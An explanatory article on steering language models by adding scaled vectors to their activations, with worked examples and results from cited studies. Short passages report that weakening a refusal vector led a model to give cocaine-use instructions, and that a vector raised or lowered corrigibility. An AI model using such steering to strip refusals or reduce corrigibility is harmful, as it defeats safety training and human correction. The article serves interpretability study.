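# Controlling Language Model Behaviour with a Single Number, Without Retraining

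## What does it mean to control a language model with one number?

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes the probability of every possible next piece of text. Its behaviour comes mostly from training, including how formal it sounds, how readily it refuses a request, and how often it agrees with a user who is wrong. People who want different behaviour usually train the model further (fine-tuning) or write different instructions. A third option, called steering or activation engineering, is to change the numbers that the model computes while it runs, without changing the trained model or the instructions. In the simplest version, an engineer multiplies a fixed list of numbers by a single number that sets the strength, then adds the result to the model's internal state at every step. A strength of 0 has no effect, while a strength of 1 or 2 may make the model more agreeable,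 for example, and −1 may make it less so.

### One token on its way through the model

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models whose learned numbers anyone can download. The larger one, used as the example here, has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens and a stack of 36 layers. The steps described here follow *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024), which explains the transformer, the standard design.

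Say the text so far is "the soup was cold". The model looks up "cold" in a table and gets a list of 2,880 numbers. This list is the first state of the residual stream, a running sum that each layer reads from and adds to. Every token position has its own stream. An activation is the list of numbers the model computes at one layer for one token, such as the state of the stream at "cold" after layer 10.

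Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. In gpt-oss-120b it consists of 64 attention heads per layer. A head scores how relevant each position is to the current one, turns the scores into weights, and takes a weighted sum of what it finds at those positions; one head might in this way carry something about the soup over to "cold". The model adds the heads' results to the stream. The second part, the feed-forward network, looks only at the current position, attention's contribution included, and adds its own result:

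stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + feed-forward output

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into 201,088 output scores (logits), one per token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax exponentiates each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives probabilities. The program draws a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

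The model's tables and matrices are its weights, about 117 billion numbers fixed during training. (The "weights" inside an attention head are different numbers, which the model computes anew for each token.) Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, while steering changes its activations, which last only until the computation ends.

The stream is the natural place to intervene because it is the only channel that carries information between a transformer's components across layers and positions, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition. A vector added at layer 13 therefore reaches every later layer and, through attention, later tokens. It also affects the output directly. Ferrando and colleagues show that, leaving aside the final normalisation, the output scores are a sum with one term per component, so the added vector contributes its own term in addition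 to any changes it causes in later layers.

Before each attention or feed-forward part, gpt-oss normalises a copy of the stream by dividing it by its root mean square (the square root of the average squared entry). This keeps the direction of the list and discards its length. For example, if the stream had two numbers instead of 2,880, (3, 4) and (6, 8) would both become roughly (0.85, 1.13). Adding (4, 0) to (3, 4) gives (7, 4), which normalises to (1.23, 0.70), a large change of direction. Adding the same (4, 0) to (30, 40) gives (34, 40), which normalises to (0.92, 1.08), a very small change. The strength of an added vector therefore depends on its length relative to that of the activation it joins, a ratio called relative strength (eta). Comparing the raw steering number across models or layers can be misleading.

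### The definition

A global scalar control uses one number to set the size of a change to a running model, without altering its weights. The change works the same way on every input, and whatever the number multiplies is fixed beforehand. The control also has a neutral value at which the model behaves as if unmodified. This value is 0 if the change adds something and 1 if it multiplies something.

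A control is "global" here if it applies to every prompt, even if it changes only one layer out of 36. The definition doesn't require behaviour to change smoothly with the number. As the number rises smoothly, the behaviour may jump, stop changing or reverse.

Five familiar ways of adjusting a model show where the line runs.

| Control | What the setting does | Neutral setting | Qualifies? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
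| Sampling temperature | divides all output scores | 1 | yes, at the output only |
| Added vector | multiplies a fixed vector that joins the residual stream | 0 | yes |
| Gain on attention heads | multiplies the output of chosen heads | 1 | yes |
| System prompt | adds text for the model to read | no scale, only an empty prompt | no |
| Trained reasoning effort | selects among learned ways of answering | none | no |

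**Sampling temperature** is one such number, though it gives only limited control. If one token's score is 2 higher than another's, the higher-scoring token is about 7.4 times as likely at temperature 1, 2.7 times at temperature 2 and 55 times at temperature 0.5. Temperature never changes the order of the tokens, so it can make the choice more or less random but cannot favour polite words over rude ones.

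Adding a constant bonus to the scores of chosen tokens can control a language model with one number. In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) use token counts from labelled texts to find which tokens mark a given reading level or degree of politeness. They then add the bonus to the best-matching tokens among the model's current candidates. On a strict reading, this method narrowly fails to meet the definition because the tokens that get the bonus change with the context. The table of token statistics and the size of the bonus stay fixed, though, and a method that gave the same tokens a bonus at every step would meet the definition.

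**An added vector** is the standard case. The vector is a fixed direction in activation space, called the steering vector, and it is multiplied by a signed number called the steering coefficient (alpha). In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) added such vectors at layer 13 of Llama 2 13B Chat, a Meta model now several generations old, and measured the average probability of the answer that matched a behaviour. For corrigibility (accepting correction or modification by humans), the probability was 0.45 at a coefficient of −1, 0.57 at 0 and 0.83 at +1. For sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), it was 0.56, 0.63 and 0.60. Both are global scalar controls, but in this test only the corrigibility vector both reduced the behaviour at −1 and increased it at +1.

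Some methods that add a vector don't meet the definition. *Representation Engineering* (2023), by Zou and colleagues, compares a fixed "reading vector" with a "contrast vector", which the program computes anew for each input by running that input under two opposite prompts. The contrast vector was clearly stronger, but it requires extra computation on every request. The definition excludes it because it isn't the same change for every input, so one drawback of controlling a model with a single number is giving up a method that works better.

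**A gain on attention heads** is another way to control a model with one number. It multiplies what selected heads write into the residual stream by a factor such as 0.5, or by 0 to silence them. *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* (2026) does this using a single factor below 1, without changing the weights. Unlike an added vector, a gain can only strengthen or weaken what a head already writes.

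**A system prompt**, the block of instructions that precedes a conversation, does not give this kind of control because it has no number that sets the size of the change. Even in "be 30 per cent more polite", the 30 is just part of the text, and nothing in the computation ties the size of the change to it.

**Reasoning effort** is the hard case, because it looks so much like a dial. Many current models let the user choose how long they work on a problem before answering, and the choice has large effects. gpt-oss-120b solves 50.4% of the problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, at low effort, 80.0% at medium and 92.5% at high. On *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of data-analysis agents, GPT-6 Astra's mean score goes from 33.3 at the lowest level to 51.8 at the highest. (The response isn't always so orderly: Qwen 3.8 Max scores 21.1, 26.3 and then 24.4 at high.)

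The effort setting still fails to qualify, because it depends on training. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to support three levels, which the user selects by putting words such as "Reasoning: low" in the system prompt. *K2-V2* (2025) describes levels that the model learned in supervised fine-tuning and that special tokens switch on. DeepSeek (2026) built its effort control into reinforcement learning, with a penalty on tokens. In each case the setting selects behaviour that training put into the weights. There is no reason to expect a model without that training to respond in the same way, and no level corresponds to an unmodified model, since the training covered all of them. This conclusion is less certain for OpenAI's closed models. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (2026) notes that the mechanism behind the effort setting in o3 and GPT-5 is proprietary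 and has no detailed public documentation, so we can only guess that it resembles the one in gpt-oss.

### The number is the easy part

Alpha is one number, but the vector it multiplies has as many entries as the residual stream is wide: 768 in the smallest GPT-2 model, 1,600 in GPT-2-XL and 2,880 in gpt-oss. Changing alpha moves the model's state along the line set by that vector. Most of the work goes into first choosing the vector, and the layer and token positions at which to apply it.

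The choice of layer alone can determine how well a steering vector works. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) searched for vectors that would make GPT-2 produce a given sentence, and scored the match with BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a maximum of 100. Vectors added in the middle of the model's 12 layers scored 100. The same procedure scored 33.99 at the embedding, before the first layer, and 6.72 just before the output matrix.

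Choosing heads for a gain is no easier, and a gain applied to the wrong heads still satisfies the definition. *Disposition Distillation* ranked the heads of a small Qwen model by how differently they behaved on right and wrong answers. The top heads showed differences of more than 1.3 standard deviations, but the average activations for right and wrong answers pointed in almost the same direction (cosine similarity 0.96 to 0.998, where 1 means identical). The paper concluded that no linear boundary separated the two groups in any head.

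### What "without retraining" rules out

"Without retraining" means that the model's weights do not change. This rules out ordinary fine-tuning and LoRA, which learns a small low-rank addition to each chosen weight matrix. *Representation Engineering* includes a LoRA method that trains adapters to imitate the effect of a contrast vector.

Some methods multiply a model's internal values without providing a single number to control its behaviour. *GAIN* (2026) freezes a model and trains a multiplier for each input to the attention output matrix in every layer. GPT-2 Large has 1,280 of these inputs in each of its 36 layers, so the method trains 46,080 multipliers. It then folds them into the weights. This is a form of fine-tuning, and it leaves no single number to adjust afterwards.

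Controlling a model without retraining it can still involve heavy computation beforehand. Subramani and colleagues found their vectors with gradient descent, the standard training method, but they applied it to the vector and kept GPT-2 frozen. The distinction between steering and retraining is not sharp, though. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) compares its added vectors to "virtual bias terms", and a vector added to the stream at every position, at a fixed strength, does exactly what an extra constant in the weights would do. In practice, steering differs because no training run adjusted the model to produce the change, and the operator can return the number to neutral on the next request.

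Using added vectors and gains requires reading and overwriting a model's activations while it runs. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can do this, and open-weight models now include very large ones, such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with 552 billion parameters in its main network, and the model in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), with 501 billion. Customers who have only an ordinary text interface to a closed model cannot do this. They are left with controls at the output, such as temperature, where the provider permits them. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026), for example, left GPT-5's temperature at 1 because the interface did not reliably accept 0.

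### Where the idea came from

In 2022 Subramani and colleagues showed that adding the right vector could make a frozen GPT-2 reproduce almost any sentence, and that the difference between average vectors for positive and negative reviews could roughly control sentiment. At strengths 0.5 and 1.0 the sentence "the taste is excellent!" did not change, at 1.5 it broke down into repetitions of "bitter taste", and at 2.0 it became "the taste is unpleasant." Their method needed a separate optimisation for every sentence. In 2023 Turner and colleagues dropped the optimisation. They ran the model on two short prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added the difference, times a coefficient, to later runs. They first claimed state-of-the-art results in reducing toxicity but withdrew the claim in a later version. The same year *Representation Engineering*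 extended the approach to concepts such as honesty and power-seeking, and treated reading a concept from activations and controlling it as parts of one task. At the end of 2023 Panickssery and colleagues, often cited as Rimsky et al. (2024), replaced the single pair of prompts with an average over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise in the vector. They called this contrastive activation addition (CAA) and tested it on seven behaviours in chat models that had already had safety training.

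## How is a steering vector found and applied?

In contrastive activation addition (CAA), an engineer runs the model on examples that show a behaviour and on examples that show its opposite, then averages the activations in each group. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages. Most other methods also start from two such groups but compute the steering vector differently.

### Contrastive activation addition, step by step

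The procedure starts with paired examples. Panickssery and colleagues wrote questions with two lettered answers and made two copies of each, one ending in the letter of the answer that matched the behaviour and the other ending in the opposite letter. Because the copies differ only in that last letter, their activations share most of the information about topic, wording and format, and subtracting one copy's activations from the other's removes this shared information.

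The engineer then chooses a layer, runs the model on every copy, and records the activation at the answer letter. The vector is

v = average of positive activations − average of negative activations

When the model is in use, the program replaces the activation h at that layer with

h′ = h + αv

Here α is the steering coefficient, and CAA makes the change at every token after the user's prompt.

Suppose the residual stream had three numbers and there were two pairs. The positive activations are (4, 1, 0) and (2, 3, 0), which average to (3, 2, 0). The negative ones are (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2), which average to (1, 1, 1). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the steering vector v = (2, 1, −1), whose length is √6, or about 2.449. If a token's activation is h = (3, 0, 4) and α = 0.408, the program adds αv = (0.816, 0.408, −0.408) and gets (3.816, 0.408, 3.592), which turns the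 activation by about 11 degrees. With α = −0.408, it gets (2.184, −0.408, 4.408).

Subtraction only removes what the two groups share. If most of the polite examples are about cooking and the other examples are not, the vector will point partly towards cooking. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) tested this effect in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, using ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. They built one set of examples with a natural mix of topics and another in which about 90% came from a single topic group. A vector made from averages scored 0.565 on the mixed set and 0.306 on the skewed one, on a scale from 0 to 2. The skewed vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, so it was mostly a topic vector. Removing the topic direction by hand brought the score back to 0.583.

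Removing a confound by hand requires knowing what it is. Xenos and colleagues' own method avoids that requirement by comparing the wanted concept with several others. It computes how the activations for each concept scatter around a common centre, subtracts the average scatter of the other concepts from that of the wanted one, and keeps the directions in which the remainder is largest. It then projects the difference of means onto those directions. The method scored 0.543 on the skewed examples without any topic labels. In the full AxBench test, on three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, it beat the plain difference of means by 75% to 151%.

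### Relative strength

The coefficient in the worked example was not a free choice. It came from a target for relative strength:

η = |α| × length of v ÷ typical length of h

The activation (3, 0, 4) has length 5. For a relative strength of 0.2, the added vector must have length 0.2 × 5 = 1. The steering vector has length 2.449, so α = 1 ÷ 2.449 = 0.408.

At a layer where the activation is ten times as long, the same coefficient gives a relative strength of 0.02, and restoring it to 0.2 would take a coefficient of 4.08. In real models, residual stream activations usually get longer from layer to layer.

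The length of v varies as well. In CAA, a coefficient of 1 adds the full difference of means, whatever its length. Other methods first scale the vector to length 1. In the example, a coefficient of 1 would add a vector of length 2.449 under the first convention and length 1 under the second. Readers can therefore infer little about another layer or model from a report that a model "responds at a coefficient of 2", unless the report also gives both lengths.

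Scaling v to length 1 fixes the vector's length, but the activations it is added to still vary in length. Xenos and colleagues therefore set the strength as a fraction of the length of each steered token's activation. The direction and the fraction stay fixed, while the added length differs from token to token. This makes settings comparable in size, but two layers may still respond differently to the same relative strength because different computations follow them, so the effect on behaviour has to be tested.

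### Other ways to find the direction

In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of turning activations into a vector, using the same source prompts and the same method of adding the vector each time. They counted an answer as a success if it showed the target behaviour and stayed readable. On Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT, with activations read from the last token of a prompt, the difference of means used in CAA succeeded 76.7% of the time, while averaging the positive activations without subtracting anything succeeded only 20.6%.

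Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. It succeeded 43.0% of the time when applied to the positive activations alone and 82.7%, the best of the five methods, when applied to the differences between positive and negative activations. The direction it finds can differ from the average difference. In the worked example, the two differences are (3, −1, 0) and (1, 3, −2). Centring them (subtracting their average) leaves (1, −2, 1) and its negative, so the first principal component runs along (1, −2, 1), almost at right angles to v. This is an extreme case because there are only two pairs. With many pairs that show the behaviour to different degrees, the main variation can lie along the behaviour itself, which would explain why the method does well in practice. A principal component also has no built-in sign, so the engineer has to decide which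 direction means more of the behaviour. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) chooses the sign that correlates positively with the labels.

A linear probe is a classifier that learns to tell positive from negative activations by taking a weighted sum of their entries. The weights form a vector at right angles to the boundary between the two groups, and this vector can be used for steering. But a probe only has to separate the groups, so its weights may miss some of the differences between them, and a vector that is good for detecting a behaviour may be poor for causing it. In the worked example, the first entry is 4 or 2 in the positive activations and 1 in both negative ones, so a probe could separate them with the weights (1, 0, 0) and ignore the other entries.

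A sparse autoencoder supplies candidate directions before anyone has chosen a behaviour to steer. It is a separate network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, called features, using only a few at any token. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as text about coffee. The network's encoder computes how active each feature is, and its decoder holds one direction per feature and adds up the active ones. Ye and colleagues ran the encoder on examples of a behaviour, looked for features that were active across the whole batch, and tried each one's decoder direction as a steering vector. The best one succeeded 70.2% of the time on Gemma. The method requires an autoencoder trained for the model being steered, and Ye and colleagues found no suitable one for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

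All of these methods take a vector from activations and then test whether it changes the output. Gradient descent instead fits the vector to a desired output. The engineer writes the text that the steered model should produce, adds a trial vector, and measures how improbable that text is. The program then computes how a small change in each entry of the vector would affect the result, adjusts the entries to make the text more probable, and repeats, as Subramani and colleagues did with GPT-2. Each vector needs its own training run, and it may fit little beyond the chosen texts.

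### The recursive feature machine

On 19 February 2026, *Science* published a study by Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan, Boix-Adserà and Belkin, first released as the preprint *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025). The study uses a recursive feature machine, an algorithm somewhat like a probe that can also fit a curved relationship between activations and labels.

The algorithm first fits a predictor f that estimates the label of a new activation (concept present or absent) from the labels of similar activations in the training set. At each training activation it then computes the gradient ∇f, the direction in which the prediction rises fastest, and combines the gradients in one matrix:

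M = average of ∇f(h) ∇f(h)ᵀ

This matrix, M, shows which directions the prediction depends on. The algorithm uses it to redefine similarity so that differences along important directions count for more, then refits the predictor and repeats. The steering vector is the top eigenvector of M for the best predictor, which is the direction to which that predictor is most sensitive. A linear probe is the special case in which the predictor f is a weighted sum. If its weights are w, the gradient is w everywhere, so M is wwᵀ and its top eigenvector points along w.

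The team extracted vectors for 512 concepts in five classes, which MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* lists as fears (such as of marriage or buttons), experts, moods, preferences for places, and personas such as Ada Lovelace. For a concept such as "conspiracy theorist", the team trained on 100 prompts related to conspiracies and 100 that were not. Finding and applying a vector took less than a minute on one A100 graphics processor and fewer than 500 training samples, according to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026). The vectors also worked in Chinese and Hindi. When the team strengthened the conspiracy vector, a model that could read images explained the "Blue Marble" photograph of Earth as a conspiracy theorist would. When they weakened the refusal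 vector, a model gave instructions for using cocaine. The preprint reports that newer and larger models were easier to steer, but the team could not test closed commercial models.

These results show that the method can work on a wide range of concepts. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) later retested the 512 concepts on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, reading activations from the same token as the *Science* study, and found that only 49.3% could be steered.

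### Which token to read, and where to add the vector

The low figure depended heavily on which token the activations came from. Davarmanesh and colleagues began each positive prompt with a prefix, such as an instruction to personify someone who is afraid of marriage, and then asked for thoughts on a general statement. Every prompt ended with the same four tokens, which announce the assistant's turn: a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. The researchers extracted vectors from each of these four tokens. The table gives the percentage of concepts they could steer with the vectors from each token.

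| Token read | Fears | Places | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opening marker | 74.5 | 76.7 | 46.4 | 36.3 | 72.5 | 61.3 |
| "assistant" | 9.3 | 6.7 | 24.7 | 13.5 | 78.8 | 26.6 |
| Closing marker (*Science* study) | 10.3 | 20.0 | 62.5 | 54.7 | 99.0 | 49.3 |
| Line break | 12.1 | 23.3 | 33.4 | 33.9 | 96.9 | 39.9 |
| Chosen by attention | 72.7 | 77.9 | 62.7 | 78.6 | 99.0 | 78.2 |

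Fears looked almost impossible to steer with a vector taken from the closing marker, but fairly easy with one taken from a token two places earlier. A failed attempt to steer a behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the model has no usable direction for it.

The last row comes from a rule that chooses, at each layer, whichever of the four tokens has the highest attention to the prefix, on the assumption that this token holds most of the concept. The same measure can replace the yes-or-no labels. Ordinary training labels a prompt 1 whether a prefix about being afraid of snakes is followed by "What is your greatest fear?" or "What color is the sky?", though the prefix should matter a great deal for the first question and hardly at all for the second. Davarmanesh and colleagues used attention to the prefix as the label instead, which raised success above 90%. Their full method reached about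 95%. Radhakrishnan co-wrote both papers, and the second uses the first one's benchmark and scoring procedure, so independent researchers still need to confirm the gain.

There is less agreement about which layer to steer. A vector added very early arrives before the model has computed much about the meaning of the text, and one added very late has few layers left to influence. Many researchers therefore pick a single layer near the middle. Xenos and colleagues used layer 15 of the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, and layer 21 in both Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The *Science* study steered nearly every layer at once.

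To find out where a concept is concentrated, Davarmanesh and colleagues counted how often the chosen token's attention to the prefix was significantly high at each layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the counts were generally highest from layer 5 to layer 20, but steering all the layers still worked best. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3, steering about 70 layers worked best, and steering roughly half of the layers worked almost as well. The concept was concentrated towards the earlier layers in the large Llama and towards the later layers in two Qwen models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. A rule such as "steer the middle layers" therefore doesn't transfer to larger models any better than a raw coefficient does.

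Finally, the engineer decides which tokens to change. Davarmanesh and colleagues add the vector at every token, including those of the prompt. Ye and colleagues add it only while the model generates its answer, which leaves the model's processing of the question unchanged. Steering the prompt changes the information available throughout the answer, because later tokens draw on earlier ones through attention.

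### Before or after the behaviour appears

A vector meant to make a model use more emoji could be built from activations collected on text full of emoji. Ye and colleagues tested this intuitive choice by comparing vectors that differed only in the source of their activations. They used 20 targets: 11 everyday things for the model to mention (such as cats or coffee), 7 styles or moods, refusal, and nonsense answers. They built each vector from 16 source prompts and tested the vectors on 1,950 combinations of target and question per model. The questions did not mention the target, and another language model judged the answers.

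The source text was a prompt asking for the behaviour, the prompt together with an answer that showed it, or the answer alone. For each text, the researchers took either the activation at the last token or the average activation over all tokens. The table shows percentage success rates, averaged over the methods of building a vector.

| Source text | Activation taken | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
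| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | last token | 33.6 | 50.6 | 58.6 | 47.6 |
| Prompt | average | 16.4 | 40.0 | 43.5 | 33.3 |
| Prompt and answer | last token | 6.0 | 21.0 | 47.3 | 24.8 |
| Prompt and answer | average | 23.1 | 52.7 | 52.1 | 42.6 |
| Answer | last token | 7.8 | 24.1 | 33.0 | 21.6 |
| Answer | average | 11.9 | 19.3 | 28.1 | 19.8 |

On average, the strongest source for a steering vector was the model's state at the end of the prompt, which contained no example of the behaviour and came just before the model would begin to produce it. Averaging over emoji-filled answers, the obvious method, was the weakest.

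Averaging over the prompt and answer together came close to the end of the prompt on average and was slightly better for Qwen. For Gemma, the result seems to depend on how the vector is built. With a difference of means, the prompt-and-answer average scored 78.6% and the end of the prompt 76.7%; with principal components of the differences, the two were level. The advantage of the end of the prompt on Gemma came mainly from methods that don't subtract activations. The study also doesn't establish how good CAA's original source is, because the answers here were free text and CAA read its activations at the letter of a multiple-choice answer.

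Ye and colleagues argue that answers are a useful source of steering vectors when the model is still carrying on the behaviour partway through them. Halfway through a cheerful reply, for example, the model is about to write more cheerful words. To separate being about to produce a behaviour from having produced it, they used 16 tasks in which the behaviour ends as soon as it appears, such as giving the opposite of a word. Activations read just before the answer steered far better than activations from text that included it. They also removed the component along the "about to produce it" direction from the answer-based vectors for the original targets. With the prompt-and-answer average, this reduced success from 52.1% to 30.5% on Gemma, from 52.7% to 33.4% on Qwen and from 23.1% to 14.9% on Llama.

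The absolute percentages are less reliable than the ranking. Each is the best result from a search over layers and strengths, and a second judge model gave much higher scores, such as 79.7% for the end of the prompt on Llama, compared with 33.6% from the first judge. The second judge rescored only six of the sources, and answers alone, averaged over all tokens, came last among them for every model. When Ye and colleagues chose the settings on one set of questions and tested them on another, the end of the prompt still scored 20 to 29 percentage points higher than the answer-only average.

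The state just before a behaviour also carries material that has nothing to do with it. One of their source texts for "dog" tells the model to write about dogs, gives examples, and then breaks off in the middle of an answer: "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". The activation at "my" reflects the coming dog, but also the question about stress and the grammar of the unfinished sentence. Ye and colleagues therefore ran the last question and the unfinished answer again without the instruction and examples, and subtracted:

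cleaned activation = activation after the full text − activation after the tail alone

They call this tail subtraction. The steering vector is the average of the cleaned activations, and the program applies it in the same way as before. On Gemma, the success rate was 28.8% without any subtraction, 60.1% with ordinary negative examples and 86.3% with tail subtraction. The corresponding rates were 40.6%, 58.4% and 72.5% on Qwen, and 16.8%, 34.8% and 54.6% on Llama. The improvement over the best conventional vector is smaller. On Gemma, principal components of the differences, taken from plain prompts, reached 82.7%.

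## What happens as the steering strength is raised?

A stronger steering vector turns the activation further towards the chosen direction. Behaviour often changes slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off. If the strength keeps rising, the output breaks down into repetition or nonsense, which is called collapse.

### How far the activation turns

Suppose the added vector is at right angles to the activation, as an arbitrary direction in a space of thousands of dimensions nearly always is. If the activation has length r, the added vector has length ηr, where η is the relative strength. The two are the short sides of a right triangle, and the new activation is the long side, with length r√(1 + η²). The cosine of the angle between the new activation and the steering vector is therefore

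cosine = ηr ÷ r√(1 + η²) = η ÷ √(1 + η²)

The activation turns away from its old direction by the angle whose tangent is η.

| Relative strength η | Cosine with the steering vector | Rotation from the original | Length compared with the original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 11.3° | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 26.6° | 1.12 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 45° | 1.41 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 63.4° | 2.24 |

Each equal increase in strength rotates the activation less than the one before. The first unit turns it by 45 degrees and the second by another 18.4, and no strength can turn it by the full 90. In *Leverage Is Not Reach*, Liu (2026) found that the measured cosine matched the formula to two decimal places at every strength on six model architectures.

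If the activation already has a cosine c with the vector, the formula becomes (c + η) ÷ √(1 + 2cη + η²). In the earlier three-number example, c is 0.163, so a relative strength of 0.2 raises the cosine to 0.346.

Later layers read a normalised copy of the stream, so they receive the rotation but not the extra length. The length still matters indirectly, because each layer adds its output to the unnormalised stream. Those outputs don't grow with the stream, so a later layer rotates a long stream less than a short one.

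In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) separated the effects of an activation's direction and length in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They first trained linear probes to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Probes given only the direction of an activation did about as well as probes given the whole activation, while probes given only its length did little better than chance.

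They then steered every token's activation to the same cosine with the steering vector in two ways. One method added as much of the vector as each token needed and let the activation get longer. The other rotated the activation and kept its length fixed. At high strengths, the fixed-length method raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, much more. When they kept the cosine at 0.7 and made the rotated activation 20% longer, perplexity fell by a factor of about 1.8, and the effect on the target behaviour changed by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

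Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that keeping an activation's length fixed leaves too little room for the rest of its information. The triangle makes this plausible, since turning an activation to a cosine of 0.7 at constant length shrinks its original contents to about 71% of their former size, whereas adding a vector leaves them intact.

The results for ordinary steering, which uses one coefficient for all tokens, fit this explanation less well, because shrinking each steered activation back to its original length made little difference. Length may matter mainly when the method forces every token to the same large angle. The study steered only one layer per model, three-quarters of the way through, and tried only length factors between 0.9 and 1.2.

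### From rotation to probability

The geometry doesn't say how much the behaviour changes. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose a simple rule for this, which uses log odds. If a behaviour has probability p, its odds are p ÷ (1 − p), and its log odds are the natural logarithm of that. Their claim is that log odds change along a straight line:

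log odds = b + aα

Here b is the value without steering and a is the effect of one unit of the steering coefficient. Suppose a behaviour starts at 5% and each step of the coefficient adds one unit of log odds.

| Steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | 5% | 12.5% | 28% | 51% | 74% | 89% | 95.5% |

Every step changes the log odds by the same amount, but the first adds 7.5 percentage points to the probability, the third adds 23 and the sixth adds about 7. An engineer who tried only steps 1 and 4 might wrongly conclude that something inside the model had switched on between them.

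Bigelow and colleagues interpret the log odds as the model's "belief" that a concept applies, for example that it should answer as a certain persona. Examples in the prompt count as evidence for the concept, and steering changes the starting point to which that evidence is added. N examples add γN^(1−k) to the log odds, where γ and k are fitted constants and the exponent makes each new example count for less than the one before. Steering and examples can therefore replace each other, so with more steering, the probability of the behaviour passes 50% after fewer examples.

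The rule assumes that the model represents the concept as a direction, roughly at right angles to the directions of other concepts. It also assumes that the probability of the concept is a logistic function of the position along that direction, which makes the log odds linear. Finally, it allows only two possibilities, the concept and its absence, and equates the probability of the concept with the probability of the matching answer.

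To test the rule, the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say various statements, using five personas with 1,000 yes-or-no questions each. They varied the steering coefficient and put between 0 and 128 examples in the prompt. They fitted the rule's constants on some coefficients and predicted the results for others. The predictions correlated with the results at 0.98, and for a 70-billion-parameter Llama the correlation was also 0.98. For personas that the model already favoured, it fell to 0.87.

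These correlations are a fairly easy test, since many S-shaped curves that rise in the right place would score well. The rule was also fitted to averages over 100 random sets of examples, so it may not describe any single prompt. And it held only from −3 to 3 for three of the personas and from −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two.

The rotation formula gives one reason to expect a limit. When the relative strength η is small, the cosine is almost equal to it, so a straight line describes the relationship well. The cosine is 11% below η at a relative strength of 0.5 and 29% below at 1. If later layers respond to the rotation, each further unit of the coefficient must eventually have less effect.

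### A theory of steering strength

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives the effect of the coefficient mathematically, but for a much simpler system than a real language model. In this system, each token belongs to exactly one concept, and each context contains tokens from only one concept. A token is more probable after a context from its own concept than after a context from another. The system stores one vector per context and uses a matrix to turn that vector into output scores, without attention, layers or normalisation. The theory also assumes that the trained system reproduces the probabilities in the data exactly.

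The steering vector is the usual difference of means. In this system, its effect on each token depends on one number, M. This is the token's average log probability after the positive contexts minus its average after the negative ones. Steering multiplies the token's probability by exp(αM), where α is the steering strength, and the program then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to 1.

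As an invented example with three tokens, suppose the vector is for joy, and M is 0 for "the", 2 for "happy" and 3 for "ecstatic".

| Coefficient | "the" | "happy" | "ecstatic" | Both joy words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 49% |
| 2 | 9% | 50% | 41% | 91% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 31% | 69% | 99.2% |
| 4 | under 0.1% | 14% | 86% | over 99.9% |

As the steering strength increases, the probability of the concept rises along an S-shaped curve, as in the log-odds account. The probability of "happy" rises and then falls, because "ecstatic" gains more from each increase. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens follow this pattern, with a single peak. Tokens outside the target concept peak at lower coefficients than tokens inside it, so there can be a useful range in which the model already favours the target concept but several of its words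 are still likely. The probability of the token with the highest M keeps rising until it is nearly 1.

The theory also covers cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error that is higher when the model gives the actual next token a lower probability. For a small coefficient, the increase in cross-entropy is

increase ≈ ½ × variance of M × α²

The variance is taken over the tokens the model would normally produce and averaged over contexts. Doubling a small coefficient makes the loss about four times as large. The researchers conclude that steering necessarily worsens overall performance, but this follows largely from the assumption of perfect training. If a model already predicts its data as well as possible, any change to its predictions increases the error.

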